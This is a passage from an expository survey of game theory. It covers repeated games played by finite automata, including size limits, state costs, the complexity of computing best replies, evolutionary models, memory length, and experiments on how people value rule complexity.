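*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* criticizes the whole approach on the grounds that cooperation usually comes from "exhausting" the machine with a pattern so complex that following it takes up all its capacity, and that noise would make such a pattern collapse. This is a fair description of the business-card equilibria, in which one wrong move during a test ends cooperation for good. It doesn't apply in the same way to size limits below T, where a two-state grim trigger is enough to sustain cooperation without exhausting either machine, though a single mistake ends cooperation under grim trigger too.

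### When one machine is larger than the other

In the dilemma, a player needs only one state to punish, because constant defection holds the other player's payoff to 1. In more complicated games, a player with a large machine might be able to push down the payoff of a player with a small one. Ben-Porath studied this in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

Matching pennies is such a game. In this model, players can't protect themselves by tossing a coin in every round, because they randomise only when they choose their machines, and an opponent with a large enough machine can work out which one it faces. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, explains Ben-Porath's construction simply. The opponent's machine goes through a list of all possible n-state machines. It plays the winning reply to the first until it loses a round, which rules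 that machine out, and then moves on to the next. Eventually it reaches the right one and wins every round from then on.

The list has n^(2n+1) × 2^n entries, or about 10^24 for n = 10. Makarov shortened it by including only what each machine does while losing, since an opponent that keeps beating a machine never triggers its reactions to winning. This leaves at most 20,480 patterns for ten states. Makarov proved that about 2^n states, times a polynomial in n, are enough to beat every n-state machine in all but finitely many rounds, and that no machine with substantially fewer than 2^n states can do it.

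Ben-Porath's main theorem is that if the size of the larger machine grows more slowly than exponentially in n, the number of states in the smaller machine, then the larger machine's advantage disappears as n grows. The player with the smaller machine can toss a coin n times before the game and build an n-state machine that repeats the results forever, whatever the opponent does. At the start of each cycle, the opponent's machine is in one of its states, and each state amounts to one guess at the next n moves.

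If n = 1,000, any one way of guessing the thousand coin tosses has about a one in seven billion chance of getting at least 600 right. An opponent with a million states has at most a million ways of guessing, so the chance that any of them gets at least 600 right is less than one in 7,000. The small player is therefore almost certain to lose less than a fifth of a penny per round, on average, to a machine a thousand times larger.

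This seems to conflict with Kalai and Stanford's finding that both players' strategies must have the same complexity in a robust equilibrium, which would prevent either player from gaining by using a larger machine. Ben-Porath explains that their result does not apply to zero-sum games, because it assumes that players cannot choose their machines at random, and these games typically have no equilibrium without randomisation.

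The zero-sum result also implies that in infinitely repeated games between two players with different size limits, the equilibrium payoffs approach those of the folk theorem as the limits grow, provided that the larger limit stays less than exponential in the smaller. Lehrer showed similarly that for players with limited recall, a longer memory brings almost no advantage unless it is exponentially longer.

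An opponent with no limit can eventually predict any finite machine. Gossner and colleagues measured how long this takes by counting strategies. If the opponent has two actions, there are roughly m^m strategies with m states, so identifying one takes about m log₂ m bits of information. A player with 1,000 states can therefore make at most about 10,000 moves that are as unpredictable as coin tosses. The fixed sequence of tosses described above provides only 1,000, and a machine can do better only by reacting to what the opponent does. Neyman had conjectured a threshold of the same order for zero-sum games of T rounds, in which a player with many more than T/log T states does about as well as a player without limits, while a player with many fewer does no better than if the opponent saw every move in advance.

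### Two machines against a third

With three players, limited memory can help two of them act together against the third. Bavly and Peretz (2019) give an example in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*. Ann chooses top or bottom, and Bob chooses left or right. Carol picks either "top and left" or "bottom and right", and loses 1 if Ann and Bob play the combination she picked. If Ann and Bob toss separate coins, Carol loses a quarter of the time. If they could always play one of the two combinations without Carol being able to predict which, she would lose half the time.

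If all three remember the whole game, Ann and Bob can't do this, because Carol sees everything they could use to coordinate. Ron Peretz showed in 2013 that if Ann and Bob recall only the last k rounds, they can come close to playing a matched sequence that repeats only every 2k rounds. If Carol remembers fewer than 2k rounds of their moves, she never sees the sequence repeat, so it looks random to her even if her memory is longer than theirs.

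Carol can respond by using her own past moves, which she also remembers, to record what Ann and Bob did earlier, although this may mean making worse moves in the meantime. Bavly and Peretz proved that if Carol recalls m rounds, Ann and Bob can't coordinate by more than an amount proportional to k/m. Carol is therefore nearly as safe as in a single round if her memory is many times longer than theirs. No fixed multiple is enough for all games, since Peretz had constructed, for every multiple, a game in which the other two can still coordinate almost perfectly. Bavly and Peretz extended their bound to finite automata.

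### Finding the best machine

An obvious objection to all these models is that they ignore the effort of finding a plan. Ben-Porath suggested that the players might have unlimited abilities but use limited devices, such as computers, to carry out their strategies. We can judge how hard the search for a plan is by a standard from computer science, where a problem counts as easy if some method solves it in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a polynomial method for finding one, and a polynomial method for any NP-complete problem would yield one for all of them.

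If Ann knows Bob's machine, she can easily find a best response. The machine's current state contains everything that matters about the past, and each of her possible moves brings a payoff and leads to another state. She needs to find the most profitable loop among the machine's n states and the best route into it. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, showed that the problem stays easy for any fixed number of players but becomes difficult if the number can grow. With ten opponents who each have a ten-state machine, for example, Ann faces ten billion combinations of states.

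Uncertainty enlarges the map in a similar way. If Bob has drawn one of several machines and Ann does not know which, she has to keep track of the state each of them would be in. Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, proved that finding a best reply in this case is not polynomial, and neither is checking whether a given machine is one. Both problems become polynomial if the number of machines Bob might be using is known in advance. The business-card equilibria, however, depend on drawing from a long list of machines, which gets longer as the limit grows. Players do not need to check such an equilibrium themselves, because Papadimitriou and Yannakakis have already proved that it is one, but players who had to discover it would face the version of the problem that is not polynomial.

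Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein (1996), in *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!*, report that Papadimitriou (1992), in *On players with a bounded number of states*, found that designing the best machine becomes harder as the size limit gets tighter, even though a tighter limit leaves fewer machines to consider. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, list the problem of finding a best reply among machines of limited size as NP-complete.

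The ten-round game against tit-for-tat illustrates why a best reply can be harder to find with fewer states. With ten states, the best reply is obvious to anyone who thinks about the last round. With five, the best reply is the machine that earns 31, and finding it requires noticing that an unprofitable defection in round four allows the same four states to count twice. A player with too few states to give every situation its own must decide which situations should share one, and the number of ways to share them is enormous.

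These results strengthen the objection. A model that limits the number of states assumes that the player can solve a harder problem than an unlimited player would face. It suits a firm that spends months designing a simple rule for its staff, or a programmer whose program must use little memory. It is less suited to a person who finds the thinking itself difficult.

Megiddo and Wigderson showed that in a finitely repeated game, a Turing machine can easily compute a best reply to another Turing machine. But John Nachbar and William Zame's *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996) proves that in discounted, infinitely repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, some strategies that a Turing machine can carry out have no best reply that any Turing machine can carry out.

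Ann's problem is harder still if she has to learn Bob's machine by playing against it. Mor and colleagues consider a machine with Q states that cooperates as long as the other player follows a certain cycle of moves. If the other player departs from the cycle, the machine punishes them until they happen to produce a particular random string. The expected time to learn this machine grows at least in proportion to 2^Q. Mor and colleagues then limit the opponent to the simplest machines that support a given pair of payoffs. Each of these has one cooperative cycle and one chain of punishments, and groups identical states together. There are fewer than 24Q³ such machines, and a player can learn in polynomial time which one it faces. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how hard an opponent is to learn.

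The distinction between known and uncertain opponents also matters in stochastic games, where circumstances change during play. In *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, Zhu and Lin (2026) showed that if all the opponents base their moves on the last K rounds and current circumstances, a player has a best reply that uses no history beyond those K rounds. This holds even if the opponents randomise in each round. If they instead draw their strategies at random before the game, as in Neyman's equilibria, finding a best reply may be computationally hard, or even impossible for any algorithm.

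## Equilibrium when every state has a cost

Neyman's model caps the size of a player's machine but doesn't penalise states below the cap, so players have no reason to use fewer. Rubinstein's 1986 model lets players choose a machine of any finite size, but when two machines earn the same payoff, players prefer the smaller one. Even this slight preference eliminates the simplest cooperative equilibrium of the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma.

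### Why grim trigger fails against itself

Suppose Ann and Bob both play grim trigger with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both cooperate in every round, so neither machine ever enters its Punishment state. Ann can delete that state, leaving a one-state machine that always cooperates and still earns 3 per round. But once Ann has no way to punish, Bob does better by defecting in every round and earning 5, and Ann then does better by defecting too. Two tit-for-tat machines also fail to be an equilibrium, because neither ever uses its defecting state.

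Rubinstein's players have lexicographic preferences, meaning that they compare machines by long-run average payoff per round and use size only to break ties. An extra state therefore matters less than any difference in payoff, however small. In *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, Muhammad and Joseph (2026) instead define a player's utility as the average payoff minus λ for each state. When both players use grim trigger, each gets 3 − 2λ. A player who deletes the punishment state gets 3 − λ, so mutual grim trigger is not an equilibrium for any λ above zero.

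The argument depends on Rubinstein's assumption that every state a player keeps has a cost in every round, however rarely the machine enters it. If only the states reached in play had a cost, an idle punishment state would have none and grim trigger would still be an equilibrium. Rubinstein defends the assumption by pointing to social institutions, organisations and human abilities, which tend to decay when people don't use them regularly. This defence fits an army or a court better than a private intention to stop trusting anyone who cheats, which takes little effort to keep.

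### Punishing first and cooperating afterwards

A machine can keep its punishment states if it uses them during play. For example, a three-state machine can have two defecting states followed by a cooperating state. It moves forward from a defecting state only if the other player also defects, and starts again if the other player cooperates. Once it reaches the cooperating state, it stays there until the other player defects, then returns to the start. Two copies defect against each other twice and then cooperate forever. Each averages 3, because two early rounds do not affect a long-run average.

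Neither player can improve on this, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium in Rubinstein's model. Always defecting takes one state and earns 1, 1 and 5 in turn, an average of 7/3. A two-state machine can't reach lasting cooperation, because it would have to defect exactly twice and then cooperate, which takes three states. A single opening defection would not be enough with these payoffs, because a constant defector would alternate between 1 and 5, averaging 3 with only one state. One opening defection is enough in Rubinstein's own version of the dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets −1.

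Rubinstein rejected such pairs as solutions because the opening states are no longer needed by round three, and a player who could change machines then would drop them. His **semi-perfect equilibrium** requires that neither player would want to switch machines at any stage of actual play. This is close to subgame perfection, but it considers only histories that the two machines produce. In a semi-perfect equilibrium, every state must keep recurring.

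This rules out permanent cooperation, because a machine that only cooperates from now on needs just one state, and a one-state cooperator invites defection. It also rules out any repeating cycle that mixes mutual cooperation with mutual defection, for a less obvious reason:

1. Take a round of the cycle in which both cooperate. If Ann defects there, Bob's machine can only jump to another point of the same cycle, since it has no other states.
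2. The jump skips some rounds. If those rounds paid Ann no more than the cycle's average, she would gain by defecting and carrying on from the new point. So they must pay her more than the average.
3. If the skipped stretch ends in mutual defections, cutting them off raises its average further. The shortened stretch ends in a round of mutual cooperation, and step 1 applies again from there.
4. Repeating this gives stretch after stretch, laid end to end, each paying above the average. Because the cycle is finite, the stretches must eventually go round it a whole number of times. But then their average is exactly the cycle's average, which is a contradiction.

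The only equilibria are constant defection and taking turns. For example, Ann cooperates while Bob defects, then Bob cooperates while Ann defects, and each averages 2.5. After cooperating, a player's machine moves to its defecting state and stays there until the other player has cooperated. The threat of continued defection needs no extra state, because the machine already uses its defecting state every other round. The turns don't have to be equal, as long as each player averages more than 1.

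### What a pair of machines in equilibrium must look like

In *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Rubinstein and Abreu (1988) went back to ordinary Nash equilibrium. They looked for properties that hold in any infinitely repeated two-player game, under general assumptions about how players trade off payoff against automaton size.

They first observe that a best reply never needs more states than the opponent's machine has. Ann's best reply to Bob's machine is, as before, a route into its most profitable loop of states. Neither the route nor the loop has to pass through the same state twice, so Ann needs at most one state for each of Bob's n states. If her machine were larger than Bob's, she could switch to one with at most n states and earn at least as much. The same holds for Bob, so in equilibrium **the two machines have equal numbers of states**.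 Kalai and Stanford also found equal complexity in two-player equilibria, but they derived it from robustness to the discount factor, without assuming that players prefer smaller machines.

It also follows that neither player gives up any payoff to save states. If Ann could earn more against Bob's machine, she could do so with at most n states, and her machine already has n. The cost of states affects which strategies the players use in equilibrium, but each still earns the most possible against the other's machine.

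In equilibrium, **no state recurs before the machine begins its final cycle again**. Hernández and Solan (2014) summarise the reasoning in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*. If one player's machine were in the same state in two different rounds of a cycle, the other player's average payoff between those rounds would have to equal the average from then on. The players could then skip the rounds in between without loss and drop the states they used there. Each machine therefore passes through its opening states once and then repeats its remaining states in a fixed order, in step with the other machine.

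Finally, **the players' actions must match one to one**, so whenever one player's action changes between two rounds, the other's must change too. Suppose instead that Ann takes the same action in two rounds while Bob's actions differ. Ann can use a single state for both rounds and rely on Bob's action to identify the round and determine her next state. This saves her a state, so the original pair was not an equilibrium. Rubinstein had already described this in 1986 as relying on a "free" service from the other player.

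When each player has two actions, matched actions allow only two kinds of play. Either the players switch together between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, or they switch between the two outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects. These pairs of outcomes are the two diagonals of the payoff table.

In the equilibrium where Bob always cooperates and Ann defects in even rounds, she averages 4 and he averages 1.5. This is no longer an equilibrium once each state has a cost. Bob needs separate states for odd and even rounds only to check that Ann doesn't defect too often, so he merges them into one, and play goes on as before. But then nothing stops Ann from defecting in every round.

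For symmetric games of this size, with lexicographic costs and long-run average payoffs, Rubinstein and Abreu characterise the equilibrium payoffs completely. All lie on one of the two diagonals, and payoffs on the main diagonal are always attainable. In the prisoner's dilemma, the folk theorem's region of possible payoffs shrinks to two line segments. One runs from 1 each to 3 each, and the other contains the pairs that add up to 5 with neither player below 1. Rubinstein and Abreu call this a "striking discontinuity", because the set of equilibria changes abruptly as soon as states have any cost. Full cooperation remains possible, but only after an opening in which both players show that they can punish.

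### Paying to watch, and games with moves in sequence

In 1990, Banks and Sundaram added the number of transitions as a second tie-breaker, after the number of states. This rules out the three-state machine above as an equilibrium strategy. Its cooperative state has two transitions, one that stays put if the partner cooperates and one that returns to the start if the partner defects. In the proposed equilibrium the partner never defects, so the second transition goes unused, like grim trigger's punishment state, and a player can remove it by letting the machine stay put in either case.

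The same happens in every state. Because the machines run in step, each state only ever meets one action of the other player and needs only one arrow. Both machines end up as clocks that play a fixed sequence whatever the other does. A player facing a clock cannot influence its future play, so the best choice in each round is the one that would be best if the game were played only once. According to Muhammad and Joseph, Banks and Sundaram find that play in every period is an equilibrium of the stage game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means constant defection. Players who save on punishment can still cooperate if they carry out the punishment first, but players who save on attention cannot cooperate.

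Piccione and Rubinstein's *Finite automata play a repeated extensive game* (1993) shows that the results also depend on whether the players choose simultaneously in each round or move in turn and see all earlier moves. For example, suppose that in each round Ann can either keep 2, which leaves Bob nothing, or trust him. If she trusts him, Bob either shares, giving Ann 3 and himself 1, or takes, giving Ann 1 and himself 3.

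Suppose first that both players write down their choices at the same time and reveal them after each round, so that Ann learns what Bob would have done even when she kept the 2. Equilibria then exist in which Ann trusts and Bob shares in some rounds, while in others Ann keeps the 2 and Bob plans to take, so their actions match as the structure theorem requires.

If Bob moves after Ann, she sees what he planned for a round only if she trusts him in it. Suppose again that Bob shares whenever Ann trusts him. She never sees his plans for the other rounds, so he can plan to share in every round, which takes only one state. The machines must be equal in size, so Ann's also has one state, and she trusts him in every round. Bob then does better by taking, so this is not an equilibrium. Equilibria in which Bob takes are also ruled out, because Ann can always secure 2 by not trusting him. The only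 equilibrium left is the one in which Ann never trusts Bob, and his threat to take requires no extra states because one is enough to carry it out.

### How large the cost can be

Lexicographic costs cover the case where states cost almost nothing. Muhammad and Joseph ask how much a state can cost before cooperation becomes impossible. They study a "password machine", which generalises the three-state machine above. It defects N times, moving forward only while the other player also defects, and then cooperates for as long as the other player does. Any departure sends it back to the start. The machine has N + 1 states, so when two copies play each other, each player gets 3 − (N + 1)λ.

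The deviation to worry about is always defecting, which takes one state. A constant defector enters the password correctly every time, collects 5 from the cooperative state, and sends the machine back to the start. That earns 1 in N rounds and 5 in one, an average of (N + 5)/(N + 1). A machine with N states or fewer can't do better, because it can't enter the password and then cooperate. A machine with more than N states can't average more than 3. The pair is therefore an equilibrium if 3 − (N + 1)λ is at least (N + 5)/(N + 1) − λ, which simplifies to

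λ ≤ (2N − 2) / (N(N + 1)).

| Opening defections (N) | States | Average from always defecting | Highest cost per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.33 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.80 | 3/10 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.67 | 4/15 |

A longer password of opening defections makes cheating less profitable but adds states, each of which has a cost. Passwords of two or three defections balance these effects best, sustaining cooperation up to a cost of 1/3 per state. This is a sixth of the 2 points per round that each player gains when both cooperate instead of defecting.

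Muhammad and Joseph use Rubinstein and Abreu's structure theorem to prove that no other machine does better. If two n-state machines settle into permanent cooperation, their defecting states all belong to the opening, and none of them can form a loop that would hold a constant defector forever. A constant defector must therefore meet a cooperative move at least once every n rounds, and earns at least 1 + 4/n on average. This puts the same ceiling on λ as a password machine of the same size does.

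A cost can eliminate other outcomes as well as cooperation. Muhammad and Joseph define four thresholds, find two exactly and bound the other two. The table gives their values for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| What must remain possible | Highest cost per state | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Every payoff pair that the folk theorem allows | 0 | Proved |
| Lasting mutual cooperation in a Nash equilibrium | 1/3 | Proved |
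| Any outcome except mutual defection in a semi-perfect equilibrium | Between 1 and 1.5 | Bounds proved, exact value of 1 conjectured |
| Any outcome except mutual defection in a Nash equilibrium | Between 1 and 2 | Bounds proved, exact value of 1 conjectured |

The zero in the first row comes from a counting argument. A player can always switch to constant defection, which needs only one state, so the extra states of an equilibrium machine can't cost more than the payoff they add. At a cost of 0.1 per state, no equilibrium machine has more than 41 states. Only finitely many machines are that small, so they produce finitely many payoff pairs, while the folk theorem allows infinitely many.

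The lower bound of 1 in the last two rows comes from players taking turns exploiting each other, which gives each an average of 2.5 with two states. A player who instead always cooperates gets 0 in one round and 3 in the next, which averages 1.5 but takes only one state. Always cooperating is therefore better than taking turns when a state costs more than 1, while always defecting is better only when it costs more than 1.5. At a cost of 0.5, for example, the players can still take turns, although they can no longer sustain full cooperation.

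The conjecture is that constant defection is the only Nash equilibrium when each state costs more than 1. Muhammad and Joseph checked every pair of machines with up to two states, and part of the space with three, for five sets of payoffs. They found no counterexample. Larger machines could still provide one, although the upper bounds limit how far above 1 its cost per state could be. For costs above 2, they prove that constant defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

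A cost on states can also support cooperation when the game has a known end. In a ten-round game, each player chooses in every round to continue or stop, and the game ends when either stops. The payoffs are those of the dilemma, with continuing as cooperation. Never stopping takes one state. Stopping in round ten earns 2 more but takes ten states, to count the rounds. If each state costs more than 2/9 for the whole game, the nine extra states cost more than they earn, and two players who never stop are in equilibrium. If each state costs less than that, counting is worthwhile and the only equilibrium is to stop in the first round. This does not carry over to the repeated dilemma itself, where play continues after a defection, so a player needs only one state to exploit an opponent who always cooperates.

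### Drawing machines at random

Hernández and Solan show that the two line segments depend on the assumptions that states are free except as a tie-breaker and that each player picks a single machine. If states instead have a small positive cost and players may choose their machines at random, then as the cost goes to zero, every payoff pair that gives each player more than the punishment payoff becomes attainable again. In the dilemma, this includes the pair of 4 and 1.5.

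Changing only one assumption does not achieve this. A small cost does not change Abreu and Rubinstein's result if each player picks a single machine. If players randomize over machines and costs stay lexicographic, there are some new equilibrium payoffs, but Hernández and Solan don't know how many.

Their equilibrium has three phases:

1. Both players defect for a while, to show that they can punish.
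2. In a "babbling" phase, they go through a long, fixed sequence of moves.
3. They repeat the cycle that gives the payoffs they are aiming for, reusing states from the babbling phase.

Reusing states removes the reason to merge them. In the earlier example, Bob cooperated in every round and saved a state by no longer distinguishing odd rounds from even ones. Here he can't merge those states, because he needs them to get through the babbling phase correctly.

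Reusing states creates a weakness, because a reused state appears in two phases and has to accept a different action from the other player in each. If Ann knew which of Bob's states were reused, she could choose whichever action gave her a higher payoff. But Bob has drawn his machine at random, and the babbling phase is long enough that she is unlikely to guess. If states were free, she could build an enormous machine to find out by trial, but the cost of states makes that not worth doing. Cooperation and unequal arrangements therefore survive here because the cost deters players from investigating each other, whereas in Rubinstein's model it led them to drop their own threats.

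### Evolution instead of choice

Another group of models replaces players' choice of machines with a population of machines in which those that earn more spread. Muhammad and Joseph review three results from such models, which differ in how they treat the cost of states.

Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson (1992) kept lexicographic costs and used a modified test of evolutionary stability, in which a population must resist small groups of newcomers. They found that a stable outcome must maximise the sum of the players' payoffs, which in the dilemma means mutual cooperation. Constant defection fails this test. If a few tit-for-tat players enter a population of defectors, they earn 1 against each defector, as the defectors do against each other, because losing the first round doesn't affect a long-run average. Against each other they earn 3. The newcomers therefore earn more on average, and their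 second state doesn't change the result because it would count against them only in a tie.

With a real cost λ per state, the newcomers start at a disadvantage. If they make up a share ε of the population, they earn 1 + 2ε − 2λ on average, while the defectors earn 1 − λ. Tit-for-tat then spreads only if ε is greater than λ/2, which is 5 percent of the population at a cost of 0.1 per state. With costs of this kind, David Cooper (1996) recovered something like the folk theorem. He used neutrally stable strategies, meaning those that no small group of newcomers can outperform. For any payoff between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, some neutrally stable strategy comes close to it when costs are small enough. Matthijs van Veelen and Julián García (2019) extended this to games with discounting. They also proved that constant defection has a uniform invasion barrier, a minimum share that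 any invading strategy must exceed.

So evolution selects cooperation when the number of states matters only for breaking ties, but not when each state has even a small cost. As in Hernández and Solan's model, a vanishingly small cost and a zero cost with a tie-breaker lead to very different predictions. This is a reason to be cautious about any claim that complexity costs favour or destroy cooperation unless it specifies how the costs enter players' preferences.

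### Remembering less than the other player

Rubinstein and Abreu's first step is that a best reply needs no more states than the opponent has. A similar result holds for memory. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that against an opponent who bases each move on the last n rounds, a player gains nothing by remembering more than n rounds. Glynatsi and colleagues' *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) considers reactive strategies, which depend only on the other player's last n moves. Against such an opponent, a player has a best reply that never randomises and depends only on their own last n moves, since the opponent reacts to nothing else.

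Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2025), in *Can I afford to remember less than you?*, proved that even less memory is enough when the stage game is additive, meaning that each payoff is the sum of one part that depends on the player's own action and another that depends on the other's. In such games, a player facing a reactive opponent who looks back n rounds has a best reply that depends on only n − 1 of their own past moves. The standard example is the donation game, in which cooperating costs the player, say, 1 and gives the other 3. Mutual cooperation then pays 2, mutual defection pays 0, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets −1, as in Rubinstein's 1986 paper.

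The proof starts with a best reply that needs to look back n moves. The reply never randomises, so it settles into a loop. The loop must contain two points at which the player's last n − 1 moves are the same but the next moves differ. Swapping the next moves at those points splits the loop into two shorter ones, which together contain the same moves by the player and the same reactions by the opponent. In an additive game only those totals matter, so the original loop's payoff is an average of the two shorter loops' payoffs, and at least one of the shorter loops is as good as the original. Repeating the step leads to a loop for which looking back n − 1 moves is enough.

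With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 this can fail, because it matters which of the player's moves coincides with which reaction. Suppose Bob always cooperates after Ann has cooperated, and cooperates half the time after she has defected. If she always cooperates, she earns 3 per round. If she always defects, she earns 5 and 1 equally often, which also averages 3. If she alternates, she earns 5 when she defects, because she has just cooperated, and an average of 1.5 when she cooperates. This averages 3.25, but she has to remember her last move. In the donation game, the same Bob gives her 2 for always cooperating, 1.5 for always defecting and 1.75 for alternating. Alternating is then halfway between the other two, so Ann needs no memory.

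With the theorem, testing whether a strategy that looks back three rounds is a best reply to itself in an additive game takes 16 comparisons with alternative strategies instead of 256. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) considers strategies that react only to the previous move, and reduces the conditions for a symmetric equilibrium to a set of linear equations and inequalities.

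These models don't penalize longer memory. Suppose instead that players break ties in favour of shorter recall, as Rubinstein's players break ties in favour of fewer states, and that Ann and Bob both use reactive strategies in the donation game. By the 2025 theorem, if Ann looks back n rounds, Bob needs to look back at most n − 1, so Ann needs at most n − 2, and so on until neither remembers anything and both defect. The theorem doesn't hold for strategies that respond to both players' past moves, so this argument doesn't apply to the password machine, which has to keep track of how far it has got.

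## Whether people avoid rules with many states

Neyman assumed that states are scarce and Rubinstein assumed that they are costly, but for decades few researchers tested whether people dislike keeping track of more states. Oprea (2020), in *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, tested this by paying people to follow rules as automata would, then measuring how much they would pay to avoid doing it again.

### The price of avoiding a rule

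Oprea's 275 subjects, mostly undergraduates, each carried out 14 rules. One was "Choose X until you see B, then switch to Y forever", which is grim trigger if X means cooperate, Y means defect and B means that the other player defected. For each rule a subject typed twenty letters, and after each one the computer displayed a random letter that the rule might require the subject to react to. At the end Oprea drew one of the 14 rules at random and paid the subject $4 for carrying it out without a mistake. There was no opponent, so beliefs about other people played no part.

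Subjects then compared each rule with a trivial task, typing the same letter over and over for $2. They stated the smallest payment for which they would carry out the rule instead, and the computer drew a payment between $2 and $6. If the draw was at least as high as the stated amount, the subject got the rule and the drawn payment. Otherwise, the subject got the trivial task. The stated amount affected which task a subject got but not the payment for the rule, so it was best to state the true amount. Oprea measured the cost of the rule as the stated amount minus $2.

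The table gives averages for some of the rules. An absorbing state is one the machine never leaves, such as grim trigger's Punishment state. Extra transitions are those beyond one per state.

| Rule | States | Extra transitions | Absorbing state | Cost | Seconds taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 2 | 1 | Yes | $0.69 | 15 |
| A four-state rule that comes to rest | 4 | 1 | Yes | $0.89 | 31 |
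| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 2 | No | $1.00 | 57 |
| A three-state rule | 3 | 2 | No | $1.29 | 67 |
| A four-state rule | 4 | 2 | No | $1.47 | 74 |
| A four-state rule with more to watch for | 4 | 4 | No | $1.73 | 74 |
| Switch after the third B, start over after an A | 4 | 4 | No | $1.23 | 49 |
| Tit-for-tat, spelled out as four steps | 4 as described | 4 | No | $1.79 | 73 |

Across all the rules, an additional state raised the cost by 24 cents, about a fifth of the average, and an additional transition raised it by 12 cents. An absorbing state lowered the cost by 20 cents and reduced the cost of each further state to about 10 cents. This is why grim trigger cost less than tit-for-tat, although both have two states: a grim trigger player who has started to punish no longer needs to watch the opponent's moves.

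Subjects seem to have been paying to avoid effort rather than mistakes. The median subject made only one mistake in 14 rules, and the estimates barely changed when Oprea kept only the subjects who had made very few. About 17 percent of subjects stated the same amount for every rule. Nearly nine in ten of the others stated higher amounts for rules with more states, although the size of the increase varied greatly among them.

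The last two rows of the table are hard for automata theory to explain. Writing out tit-for-tat twice doesn't change what it prescribes, so the long version still has two states by Kalai and Stanford's definition. But subjects wanted 79 cents more to carry it out. They seem to have reacted to the rule as Oprea described it, without looking for the smallest machine that would do the same job.

The number of states overstates the cost of the rule that waits for the third B. The rule needs an automaton with at least four states, but it cost 50 cents less than another rule with the same numbers of states and transitions, as much as removing two states would save. Oprea attributes the lower cost to people keeping a running count in their heads, as a slightly more powerful machine with a separate memory could. This weakens the idea that people can't count to the last round of a dilemma because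 each round takes another state. But counting to three is easy, and the experiment didn't test how the cost grows with longer counts.

Practice reduced the cost of following a rule. Oprea had 84 subjects repeat one of the two costliest rules ten times, and by the end they needed two-thirds as long. Among the 42 who had made almost no mistakes at the start, the cost fell by 48 cents, as much as two states add. When Oprea then changed the letters but not the structure of the rule, about half of this saving remained, and nearly all the gain in speed vanished. The cost per state therefore depends on how familiar the particular rule is, whereas the models treat it as fixed for each person.

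In one version of Oprea's experiment, 111 subjects could see only the latest letters, and the rules cost them no more than they cost subjects who could see the whole history. In another, 54 subjects saw all twenty letters at once and had to predict the last letter that someone following the rule perfectly would type. Running the rule in their heads cost 30 cents more than acting it out, which is more than an additional state adds. Automata models, by contrast, assume that players can trace what the other player's machine will do at no cost.

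### Letting the computer keep track

Someone who would pay to avoid typing letters might still use a complicated rule when it earned more. Banovetz and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, studied this with a two-armed bandit, a problem in which a person repeatedly chooses between two options, called arms, and learns what an arm pays only by trying it.

Whichever arm a subject chose first gave 65 points every time. The other arm also gave a fixed amount, which was equally likely to be 0, 65 or 100 points. After each round, the game had a 90 percent chance of continuing. The best strategy is to try the other arm straight away. A subject who never does so can expect 650 points over an average of ten further rounds, while one who tries it and goes back if it gives 0 can expect 745.

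The best plan needs at least three states. Two are for the first arm, because a player who receives 65 points from it should switch if the other arm is untried but stay if the other arm is known to pay 0. The third is for the other arm. A player who chooses the starting arm anew in each game needs a fourth state to track which arm came first. Always starting with the same arm saves that state without lowering earnings, but using fewer than three states lowers them. Sticking to one arm forever takes one state, as does picking arms at random.

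Banovetz and Oprea recruited 60 people online for each version of the experiment, and each person played 20 games. In the basic version, subjects had to keep track of everything themselves. They chose an arm by typing a letter. The letters and their positions on the screen changed every round, so subjects could not keep a finger on the right key. In the assisted version, the screen showed what each arm paid once the subject had tried it.

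In the second half of the experiment, 35 percent of subjects without the display followed an optimal rule, 18 percent hardly ever explored, and 42 percent switched arms more or less arbitrarily. With the display, 72 percent followed an optimal rule, 12 percent hardly ever explored, and 3 percent switched more or less arbitrarily. Subjects without the display earned about a quarter less than they would have with optimal play.

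Among optimal players who had done well on a comprehension quiz, 75 percent of those without the display always started with the same arm, which saves a state. With the display, 79 percent varied the starting arm and so used the four-state rule. Rubinstein's tie-breaking preference predicts that people will save a state when doing so costs no money. It can't explain the subjects who gave up earnings, who are better described by a positive cost per state, as in Muhammad and Joseph's model.

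The design isolates the effect of the number of states because the two versions differed in little else. The payoffs, risks and timing were identical and the instructions nearly identical, so risk aversion or confusion about the game should have produced the same behaviour in both. There was also no other player, so nobody had to guess what someone else would do or choose among several equilibria.

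Two further versions tested other explanations. In one, subjects also had to remember a string of letters while they played. They took nearly twice as long over each decision, but the mix of rules was almost the same as in the basic version, so general difficulty does not push people towards simpler rules. In the other, 61 subjects played ten games with the display and then ten without it. Without the display, 38 percent switched to a rule with fewer states, compared with 7 percent of subjects who kept it. They had all learned the game with the display, so the change can't be due to their failing to discover the best rule.

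The display put a question mark under each untried arm, which hinted that players should try it. If the hint worked only while it was on the screen, its effect would also have ended when the display disappeared. This could explain some of the difference in exploration, but not why unassisted players stuck to one starting arm, since the question marks had no bearing on that choice.

This also appears to conflict with Oprea's earlier finding that showing people the history did not make rules easier to follow. But people given a list of past letters still had to work out which state the rule was in, whereas the bandit display showed them the state.

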